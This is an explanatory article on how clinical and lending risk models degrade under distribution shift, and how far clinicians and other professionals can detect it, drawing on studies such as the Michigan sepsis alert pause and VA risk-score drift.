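# Human judgment as a safeguard when clinical and financial models meet distribution shift

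## What is distribution shift, and what would it mean for a person to notice it?

Distribution shift, which medical writers often call dataset shift, is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data it later receives. A predictive model is a computer program that estimates how likely it is that, for example, a hospital patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a borrower will stop repaying a loan. Hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to watch or treat, and banks use them to decide whom to lend to and at what price. If the patients or borrowers change, the estimates can become wrong while the program keeps producing them exactly as before. Hospitals and banks commonly rely on the professionals using these models to notice the shift.

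Developers build a model from records of past cases. Each record contains inputs, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and the known outcome. Training adjusts the weight the model gives each input until its estimates closely fit the recorded outcomes. The developers then test the model on records they kept out of training. A good test result is evidence of how well the model will do on new cases only to the extent that those cases resemble the old ones.

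New data must resemble the training data more closely than one might expect, because training does not separate patterns caused by disease from those caused by a particular hospital's habits. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) points out that a powerful model can use the machine that took an X-ray, the doctor who ordered a test, or whether the test took place at a weekend. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. It did fairly well on ordinary test images, but little better than guessing when researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, symptoms, type of scanner and urgency of the order. Much of its apparent skill had come from the circumstances of the X-ray, which another hospital would not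 share.

Lasko and colleagues trace the problem of distribution shift back to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on data from elsewhere.

### Three types of shift

The usual classification goes back to a 2012 paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out that paper's definitions. Here x stands for a case's inputs and y for its outcome. P(x) is how common each combination of inputs is, P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(y|x) is the risk of the outcome for a case with those inputs.

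In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. That is, the mix of cases changes, but each kind of case carries the same risk as before. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives the example of an urban hospital whose patients change when it takes over rural medical practices. In lending, banks tightened their standards after the 2008 financial crisis. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compared American home loans from 2006 and 2010 in the data of Fannie Mae, a company that buys and guarantees mortgages. The share that defaulted fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly because banks had stopped lending to the riskiest applicants. Covariate shift does harm when it brings in many cases of a kind that was rare in the training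 data, because the model's estimates for those cases were already weak.

Prevalence shift means that the outcome becomes more or less common. In the strict definition, P(y) changes while P(x|y) does not, so people with the outcome have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do people without it. University hospitals may treat more patients with a given disease than regional hospitals do, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that a model developed where the disease is common will tend to overstate the risk where it is rarer. For lending, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, used loans from the American online lender LendingClub. The default rate was 15.6% for loans made in 2013 and 23.3% for loans made in 2016.

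Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same inputs imply a different risk. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Newer tests detect much smaller amounts, so a "detectable" level no longer means what it did when older models were trained. In a lending example from the mortgage data, Lesnik and Schäfer applied a model trained on 2006 loans to 2010 borrowers with credit scores below 706. It predicted that 2.4% would default, but 2.77% did, about 15% more.

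The boundaries between these types of shift are not always clear. If an outcome becomes rarer for everyone, a patient with given inputs is at lower risk than before, much as can happen under concept shift. But a pure prevalence shift multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so a single correction repairs all the estimates, whereas concept shift raises the risk of some kinds of case relative to others and usually calls for a new model. Writers also disagree about how to define covariate shift. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the requirement that P(y|x) stay constant, on the ground that an unmeasured cause can alter the patients and their risks together.

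### How a model can rank well and still give wrong risks

Whether a shift has damaged a model depends partly on the measure of accuracy used. The table shows two sets of 1,000 invented hospital patients, one from before the outcome became rarer and one from after. The model sorts them into three groups by predicted risk, and the hospital flags everyone in the top group for extra attention.

| Predicted risk | Patients before | Had the outcome | Patients after | Had the outcome |
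|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (flagged) | 200 | 50 (25%) | 180 | 20 (11%) |
| 10% | 300 | 30 (10%) | 300 | 12 (4%) |
| 4% | 500 | 20 (4%) | 520 | 8 (1.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 40 |

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Before the shift, calibration is perfect in every group. Afterwards, the predicted risks add up to about 96 patients with the outcome, but only 40 have it.

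Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the outcome, falls from 25% to 11%. A nurse who used to find one real case in every four flagged patients now finds one in nine.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the model ranks patients. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the first patients, 100 had the outcome and 900 did not, which makes 90,000 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The model ranks 51,900 pairs correctly and ties on 25,200, which count as half, so the AUROC is 64,500 divided by 90,000, or 0.72. The same calculation for the later patients also gives 0.72. The shift has changed how many patients have the outcome, but the top group still contains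 half of those with it and a sixth of those without it.

AUROC cannot detect miscalibration because it depends only on how a model ranks predicted risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would make even a woman who almost certainly has cancer appear safe, but the AUROC would not change.

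Real models behave this way too. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. According to Van Calster and colleagues, 4.1% of patients died at the start, against an average prediction of 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The researchers also pointed to better surgical care, which would have lowered the death rate. This looks like covariate and concept shift at the same time.

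*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracked four models in routine use within one large healthcare organisation. One of them predicted transfers to intensive care. In its first six months, its AUROC slipped only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. (The slope should be 1; a lower value means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low.) Kopanitsa calls this early stage "silent calibration failure". Anyone who watched only the AUROC would have seen little wrong for half a year. Later the AUROC fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71. This pattern isn't universal, since a model that worked from medical images lost more in ranking than in calibration. Four models at one organisation are also a small sample.

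Shoeibi and colleagues trained three kinds of model on LendingClub loans from 2013. These models also ranked the 2016 borrowers about as well as before, but their predicted risks no longer matched the actual default rates. Shifting every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale removed most of the mismatch, as one would expect from a prevalence shift. However, the correction used the actual default rate of the 2016 loans, which no lender knows when it makes a loan. The researchers could not identify the cause from the data, and their tests were too coarse to rule out a modest concept shift.

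Inaccurate risk estimates matter because people act on them at fixed thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of heart disease with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20% risk, doctors would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment using the well-calibrated model and 206 using the other, which overstated risk. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted default would similarly misprice its loans if its model misestimated the risk.

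### Correcting a case and detecting a shift

A professional who works with a model can correct its error in a single case or detect a shift. Correcting a case means rejecting or changing one wrong output. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient's fever has a harmless cause may choose not to act on a sepsis alert. A decision not to follow the model is called an override. A professional detects a shift by concluding that the model as a whole has become less reliable for the patients or conditions it is now used for.

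Someone who is good at correcting cases may not be good at detecting shifts, because even a model that is working as expected is often wrong. In the table, before the shift, 150 of the 200 flagged patients never have the outcome, and half of the patients who do have it get no flag. A doctor who overrides one of those 150 flags is right about the patient but learns almost nothing about the model. An analyst who compares a year's predictions with a year's outcomes may detect a shift without correcting a single case. An experiment in which doctors reject bad advice therefore measures correction, and it takes a separate argument to show that the same doctors would have recognised a failing model.

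Detection also differs from performance drift, which is a measured change in a model's accuracy over time, whatever its cause. A spreadsheet can record drift even if nobody reads it.

Human judgment can work as a safeguard against distribution shift only if people notice that something is wrong, attribute it to the model, and get the model changed or switched off. The evidence from hospitals, banks, Zillow's home-buying business and controlled experiments should be judged by how many of these three steps people completed.

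A person can notice distribution shift through their own experience or through figures on the model's accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to watch for predictions that disagree with their own judgment, and to consider whether anything about their patients or practice has recently changed. Accuracy figures tend to come late because they depend on outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, the wait was one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses. In lending, the wait can be years, because a borrower may repay for a long time before defaulting.

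Attribution means deciding that the problem is the model rather than bad luck or an unusual patient. Even full data can leave this uncertain or mislead. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on emergency visits in Southampton, England, from before the COVID-19 pandemic to predict which patients the hospital would admit. During the pandemic, the model's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.826, but its positive predictive value rose because the hospital was admitting a larger share of the people who came. The researchers found it hard to tell from the accuracy figures alone whether the model was seeing more patients of a kind it had always handled badly or whether the relation between symptoms and admission had changed.

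The mortgage data could have misled a person in a similar way. Among borrowers with scores below 706, defaults fell from 6.36% in 2006 to 2.77% in 2010. The low-score borrowers whom banks still accepted in 2010 were better in other respects, and the old model, which took those into account, predicted even fewer defaults than occurred. The model was therefore too lenient, but a loan officer who saw the two default rates would reasonably have concluded that such borrowers had become safer and that the model was, if anything, too strict.

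The person who notices the shift often lacks the authority to change the model. A doctor can override an alert, but someone else normally decides whether to recalibrate the model, retrain it on new data or turn it off. If she correctly concludes that the model is failing but her warning doesn't reach anyone with that power, she protects only her own patients. Finlayson and colleagues assign these decisions to a governance committee that makes concerns easy to report and tells the clinician what came of them. Such a committee at the University of Michigan switched off a sepsis model in April 2020. Bank supervisors want a model's reviewers to have enough standing to get it changed.

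## Why might a clinician notice a failing model before anyone else?

In their 2021 letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues made the case for relying on clinicians to detect distribution shift. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that switched off a sepsis model early in the pandemic. The letter is mostly a checklist, with no formal argument, but its advice depends on three premises.

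One reason is that clinicians see facts the model lacks. A model receives only what the hospital records in a form it can use. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a patient who tells her doctor which treatment she would prefer, but nobody enters this in her record. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) estimated that physicians judging whether an infection was bacterial relied more, on average, on diagnostic information about the individual than on the type of patient. About 40% of them seemed to make little use of patient type, which is the kind of information a model handles well. Combining the model's predictions with what these physicians learned from diagnosis could therefore improve decisions substantially.

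Clinicians also hear early about new tests, treatments and diseases. A doctor may learn the same day that the laboratory has replaced a test, whereas confirmed diagnoses can take weeks to reach the people who calculate a model's accuracy.

A clinician forms her own judgment of a patient at the bedside, so she can compare it with the model's output before anyone knows the outcome. If the two begin to diverge, she has a reason to suspect the model.

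In their letter, Finlayson and colleagues therefore conclude that recognising a shift takes both vigilant clinicians and technical oversight. They do not claim that clinicians will always notice a shift first.

### What the checklist asks people to do

The checklist has fourteen questions, grouped under changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. Each has an example and separate tasks for front-line clinicians and the governance committee.

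A model can fail when a hospital changes its technology, including scanners, laboratory tests and record-keeping software. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory results and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data came from a new software system that recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Before a hospital changes its software, the committee should check that each input will still reach the model with the same meaning. Afterwards, it should watch for statistical changes in the model's inputs and outputs. Clinicians should report data that the update has put in the wrong place and any model that seems to treat some patients differently since the update.

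A model for rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which serves patients who have difficulty paying for care. Because performance can drop like this when the setting changes, the committee should consider running a model silently at a new site before showing its output to anyone. During the silent period, only the committee can notice a problem, because clinicians have no output to compare with their own judgment. Once clinicians can see the output, they should say if it makes less sense than it did elsewhere.

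As an example of changed behaviour, the supplement describes what happened when the American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had apparently begun to give the diagnosis to patients who were less ill. Clinicians should flag models that depend on diagnostic codes, because coding practices may have changed since training. The committee should monitor accuracy and calibration, and ask clinical and administrative staff what coding changes are coming.

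Clinicians can do most of the front-line tasks without spotting a model error. In eight of the fourteen rows, they only have to report a change in patients, equipment or practice, or name a model that such a change might affect. In four rows they have to flag output that looks wrong, in one they have to do both, and in the last they have to guard against their own biases.

The eight rows are the most convincing part of the letter. A nurse can report a new laboratory test before the model has made a bad prediction, and she doesn't need an opinion about the model's accuracy to do so. Her report gives the committee a reason to check for a shift, though she has not yet detected one. The four rows about wrong output are more demanding, because for three of them clinicians must notice that a model overpredicts or underpredicts risk for a whole group of patients or a whole season, which they can't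 see from a single patient.

### The broken leg

The idea that a person may know a decisive fact that a formula omits long predates hospital AI, and the American psychologist Paul Meehl discussed it in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Some psychologists of the time, including Gordon Allport, objected to statistical prediction because they saw every person as unique. Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl generally sided with the statistics but allowed for an exception. If a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we should abandon the 90% estimate.

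The example works because a broken leg is easy to verify, makes the outcome almost certain, and is rare enough that the formula's builders had no reason to include it. Many of the things that lead a professional to override a formula have none of these properties.

A broken leg affects only one professor, so it justifies correcting that professor's prediction but gives no reason to doubt the formula for anyone else. To detect a shift, a person needs to know about something that affects many cases at once, such as the cinema closing. A new disease or a change of laboratory test is more like the closed cinema than the broken leg. The letter's argument is strongest for facts of this kind.

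In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and reverse more correct predictions than wrong ones. Simple arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no forecasts about 100 people and gets 80 right, and a professional reverses 20 of its forecasts. If she picked those 20 at random, she would on average turn 16 correct forecasts into errors and correct 4 errors, leaving 68 right. To improve on the formula, she has to choose cases in which it is wrong more than half the time.

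Some of the largest studies of human overrides come from criminal justice, where officials can overrule a score that predicts reoffending. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people under supervision by US federal probation officers. Officers changed the tool's risk category for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher one. For these people, the AUROC for predicting a new arrest was 0.67 with the original categories and 0.56 with the adjusted ones. About half of the overrides followed a policy on particular groups, mainly sex offenders, and did not depend on an officer spotting something unusual. But the AUROC also fell when officers used their own discretion, from 0.67 to 0.63. Their most common reason was a substance abuse problem, which they were counting twice because the tool already took it into account.

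*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found the same pattern when it pooled studies of several such tools. Among offenders whose category an assessor had changed, the AUROC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after.

Some people do correctly override a model using information it lacks, however. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges in a large American city with the algorithm that advised them. For each judge, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the same share of people. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues,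 but they seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The less accurate judges tended to overreact to striking events. They detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Doctors get better feedback than judges, since a doctor often learns within days whether a patient had the disease, while a judge never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Even so, the evidence on doctors isn't much more encouraging than the evidence on judges. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) sorted patients into groups that an algorithm could not tell apart from their recorded data, and tested whether physicians' judgment improved on predicting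 each group's average. In 724 patients, adding that judgment reduced the mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) from 0.144 to 0.136. That difference was too small to rule out chance, although the physicians may have helped with certain groups.

None of these studies was designed to test what people do after a shift. If a shift makes a model wrong more often, overriding it does less harm. In the invented example above, even random reversals would help once the formula was right less than half the time. But if someone constantly overrides a model while it works, her disagreement gives her little evidence that it has started to fail.

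### How well the argument survives its objections

Finlayson and colleagues list many shifts but give no figure for how often clinicians notice one. Their examples mostly show that shifts happen. Researchers found the loss of accuracy in the intensive care software and the arthritis model by analysing data. The letter's main example of clinical judgment diverging from a model is the Michigan sepsis alert, and one success is not enough to estimate how many failures went unnoticed elsewhere.

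The closest figure to a detection rate comes from simpler software. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) reviewed five years of records for 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon. An expert picked out 21 alerts with odd firing patterns, and the researchers confirmed that four had malfunctioned. Neither the hospital's analysts nor the clinicians using the alerts had previously identified any of the four. One was a flu vaccination reminder that staff had forgotten to switch on for two winters. Another, about the blood thinner enoxaparin, had fallen from at least 60 alerts a month to fewer than 10.

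This result is weak evidence against the letter. The alerts followed fixed rules and did not estimate risk, and their faults came from mistakes in maintaining the rules or the data they used, so they were not distribution shift in the ordinary sense. Three of the four alerts had also stopped or nearly stopped appearing, and a busy doctor is unlikely to notice a missing reminder. But the fourth, for patients with coronary artery disease, had at least doubled from about 200 alerts a month, and nobody had identified that fault either.

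Clinicians may be the first to notice a failing model simply because nobody else is looking. Malfunctions in clinical decision support systems are common. According to Kassakian and colleagues, 27 of the 29 officials in charge of clinical information systems surveyed in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* said they had experienced one. In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, an interview study in an Australian health district, informatics staff said they depended on clinicians to tell them about errors. "You don't have anything that can alert you," one explained. Even clinicians who miss most faults can be worth listening to if the alternative is to find none. But this is an argument for having some kind of monitoring, and it would be much weaker in a hospital that routinely checked its models' accuracy.

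A more basic difficulty is that a clinician's experience comes from the same past as the model's training data. Both learned what a fever or a laboratory result means from earlier patients, and a new disease can mislead both. Finlayson and colleagues note that clinicians have also struggled to adapt to the newer troponin tests, in which a positive result no longer points almost exclusively to a heart attack. A doctor who reads the new result in the old way will agree with an outdated model, so she will see no conflict that might make her suspect they are both wrong.

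Clinicians can know that something has changed before they know what it means. A doctor can read a notice from the laboratory, hear from colleagues in another city or recognise that a patient's symptoms do not fit any disease she knows. A standard risk model produces another number without signalling that anything has changed. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the level of flu in the United States, relied too heavily on seasonal patterns and missed the swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual season. Any doctor who followed the news knew about swine flu and had good reason to distrust a tool based on ordinary flu seasons, even though she could not have given the correct number of cases.

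Clinicians are much better placed to notice changes that somebody announces or that look strange at the bedside than gradual ones. The supplement cites a model of cardiovascular risk in England whose predictions became badly miscalibrated over time, most plausibly because more people were taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Doctors knew about statins because they were prescribing them, but they could not have learned from any single day or patient that the model's risk estimates were now too high.

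When a clinician disagrees with a model, either could be wrong, and the evidence on overrides suggests that it will often be the clinician. A hospital that switched off a model whenever doctors disliked its output would therefore lose some good models. Finlayson and colleagues ask the clinician only to report a concern, and the committee then compares the model's predictions with outcomes. A mistaken report takes up some of the committee's time, but ignoring a correct one may leave a bad model running, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms. Reports are also more informative together than singly. If doctors on several wards who used to find a model sensible all begin to say that it overstates risk, something has probably changed, though the change may be in the doctors.

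That answer requires clinicians to form their judgment independently of the model, but many see its output first. The last question on the letter's checklist concerns this problem, with mammography as the example. Software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays seemed to help radiologists in early studies, but some later analyses found that they performed worse with it. The letter attributes this to automation bias, which means following a system's output despite available information that it is wrong. It advises front-line clinicians to understand what each system is for and to "strive to remain vigilant for cognitive biases", but does not explain how.

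## What happened to hospital prediction models when COVID-19 arrived, and who noticed?

The best-known example of clinicians noticing a distribution shift comes from the University of Michigan's hospital in the spring of 2020. The hospital was using a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI). Michigan set its alert threshold at 6. After COVID-19 patients began to arrive, nurses reported that alerts had risen to a level that "felt untenable", in the words of Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's committee on clinical AI. The hospital paused the alerts in April, between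 three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Singh co-wrote two accounts of the pause, which differ on what went wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* describes the alerts as "spurious" and attributes them to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often came from a virus. Four months later, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) were more cautious in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They wrote that distribution shift could have caused the increase in alerts, but that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital with stretched resources.

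### A rise in alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong and colleagues counted how often the Epic model's scores reached Michigan's threshold at 24 hospitals in four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients (953 of 10,159) set off an alert on an average day. Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

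Part of the jump from 9% to 21% came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, because the people who come in for them are less ill than most other patients. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have amounted to only 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before or whom the model scored wrongly.

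Wong and colleagues could not tell these two explanations apart because they did not measure the model's accuracy. The burden the nurses noticed would have been the same if every additional alert had been correct. Many of the model's alerts at Michigan had been false even before the pandemic, so more alerts would have been tiresome even if the proportion of false ones had not changed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that accuracy fell. Researchers later measured how well the same model predicted sepsis at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. The patients who remained in hospital in April 2020 were sicker than usual, so the model may have done worse with them too. But the researchers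 compared hospitals with one another, so their results don't show that the model got worse at any one hospital after COVID-19 arrived.

Whatever change the nurses noticed, they noticed it quickly. The four health systems together still had a normal number of alerts, 911 a day, in the second week of the pandemic. That rose to 1,042 in the third week and 1,363 in the fourth, when Michigan paused its alerts. Pausing may also have been right even if the model was as accurate as ever. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so it may not have suited patients with COVID-19.

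It is unclear what the other three health systems did. University of Michigan IHPI quotes Singh as saying that many hospitals seem to have had a rise in sepsis scores, but neither the article nor the study mentions a pause anywhere else. Epic declined to comment on the findings, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. In the same month that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, Epic was promoting a different model, which predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Some hospitals were relying on it for COVID-19 patients, and a doctor in Washington state says in Epic's *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) that it "is helping save lives".

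At Michigan, nurses clearly noticed that something was wrong, and the committee clearly had the power to stop the alerts. Human judgment also requires attributing the problem to the model, and that step is doubtful because neither published account gives figures that compare the alerts with the patients' diagnoses.

### Why fewer of the flagged veterans fell ill

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score called Care Assessment Needs to estimate the chance that a patient will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The score covers more than 5 million people a year. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) calculated it for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked patients' outcomes by the following March. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell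 from 18.3% to 14.3%.

As with the invented hospital patients earlier, this positive predictive value can fall simply because the outcome has become rarer. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Let p be the share of people who have the outcome, s the share of those people whom the model flags (its sensitivity), and f the share of everyone else whom it flags (its false positive rate). Then:

positive predictive value = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

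Suppose a model flags 50% of the veterans who have the outcome and 8.5% of those who do not. In a group of 100,000 with an outcome rate of 3.8%, it would correctly flag 1,900 people and wrongly flag 8,177, for a positive predictive value of about 19%. If the outcome rate fell to 3.0% and the flagging rates stayed the same, it would correctly flag 1,500 and wrongly flag 8,245, and the value would drop to about 15%. The outcome rate among the real veterans also fell from 3.8% to 3.0% over the period, which alone would account for about three and a half of the four percentage points lost in positive predictive value.

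The remaining half point comes from how the Veterans Health Administration uses the score. The score is a percentile rank, so a cut-off at the 90th percentile flags a tenth of all veterans every year. If fewer people have the outcome, more of those flagged will be people without it. With sensitivity still at 50%, the false positive rate rises from 8.4% to 8.8%, almost exactly the rise that Kolla and colleagues measured, and the positive predictive value falls from 19% to 15%.

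The 18,288 additional false positives that Kolla and colleagues reported therefore occurred almost entirely because the outcome became rarer. The model's AUROC stayed stable, but its calibration worsened among the patients with the highest predicted risks, who are the most likely to receive extra care. A care team that used to find one true case among every five or six flagged veterans now found one in seven. However, some of the veterans counted as false positives may have been as ill as their scores implied. People avoided hospitals during the pandemic, and a sick veteran who stayed at home and survived would count as a false positive.

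The pandemic may not explain the whole decline. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the scores of 2016 and 2018, and they linked the later changes to COVID-19. But in their yearly figures, the positive predictive value fell from 18.4% for the scores of December 2018 to 15.7% for those of December 2019, the largest fall between any two years. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, when COVID-19 was only beginning to fill American hospitals. Something else had probably reduced admissions that winter, or the number recorded.

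Kolla and colleagues did their analysis between January 2023 and December 2024, and they mention no earlier warning from clinicians. Staff would have found the change hard to see. The model flagged the same number of people as before, so there was no surge like the one at Michigan. Administrators were tracking the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit (palliative care relieves the symptoms of serious illness), which stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Over the same years, the share of visited veterans who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

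Models for COVID-19 patients also kept much of their ability to rank patients by risk, while other performance measures changed. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* retested one model on 2,892 later admissions to the six hospitals where it was first validated. Most measures declined only modestly, but positive predictive value fell further, probably because far fewer patients now died or needed a ventilator. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality* followed a model through three waves of the pandemic in Barcelona. The average predicted risk of death rose from 18.1% to 23.5%, but the actual death rate stayed at about 20%. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.79, a difference that could be due to chance.

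### Missing prompts for patients with cancer

The pandemic reduced the number of patients flagged by a model at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer centre. The model, Conversation Connect, estimates the risk that a patient will die within 180 days. If the risk is at least 10%, it prompts the clinician to consider discussing the care the patient would want near the end of life. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues studied 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020 in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (2022). Before the pandemic, the model missed 41.0% of the cases in which the patient died within 180 days. Between June and December 2020, it missed 57.5%.

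The patients' overall death rate was about the same, so they had not become healthier. Their records had changed because they were having fewer blood tests, and Conversation Connect uses information from the previous six months, including laboratory results. The share of appointments with no recent laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The average predicted risk was 1.5% at these appointments and 14.0% at those with a recent test. Some patients without tests were at low risk, but others had just stayed away from the laboratory. Over a quarter of appointments had also moved to telephone or video.

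*Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the journal version published that November, again reports a substantial and lasting decline in how many high-risk patients the model identified. It adds that neither the model's overall ranking of patients nor its calibration got markedly worse. The ranking result makes sense, because if many scores fall together, more dying patients end up below the 10% threshold even though the order of patients hardly changes. The calibration result is more puzzling, because a model that flags fewer people while just as many die should be underestimating risk, unless the errors affect too few patients to show up in an overall measure.

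Parikh and colleagues found the decline with an interrupted time series, which compares the level after an event with the trend before it. They posted their results more than a year after the period they studied. To find the decline sooner, an oncologist would have had to notice that prompts were missing. She knew that her appointments had moved online and that her patients were having fewer blood tests. To connect this with the model, she would also have had to know that it tended to rate patients without recent tests as low risk.

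### Did emergency and surgical models collapse?

The AUROC of Southampton's emergency-admission model fell by only 0.03, and it did not fall immediately. Duckworth and colleagues calculated the model's accuracy week by week and found no measurable drop in the first weeks of March 2020, although fewer people were already walking in and fewer had wounds or similar injuries. In this case, staff could have known about a shift before the model's accuracy measurably fell. When accuracy later fell, the model, set to catch 75% of admissions, wrongly predicted admission for more of the people whom doctors sent home. No doctor received these predictions, because the researchers tested the model on stored records.

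Other emergency-admission models did well during the pandemic, but people kept updating them. In London, researchers adapted their forecasts to changes in how long patients waited for a bed and retrained the models on data from after the outbreak. According to *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, the new forecasts still beat the usual method, a six-week rolling average. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a simulation over five years that included the pandemic, a model retrained every week had a mean AUROC of 0.843, and monthly retraining worked about as well. Neither result shows how an unchanged model would have performed. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* notes that there has been little research on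 drift in this kind of model.

The largest drops came from models of death after surgery at a university hospital in Munich. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models on operations from 2014 to 2019. They tested them on patients from January to March 2020 and then on patients from April and May, during the first wave of the pandemic. The mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all possible thresholds, fell from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in both periods, so a rarer outcome cannot explain this fall, although it could explain the one among the veterans. Giving older cases less weight, training only on the latest six months and rescaling the inputs all failed to prevent the decline.

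This apparent collapse depends on very few deaths, since only 22 of the 2,251 patients in the first-wave data died. Testing 269 models on the same 22 deaths is much closer to running one test than 269, because a few unusual deaths could lower all the scores together. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) used the same hospital's first-wave patients, so it is not independent confirmation.

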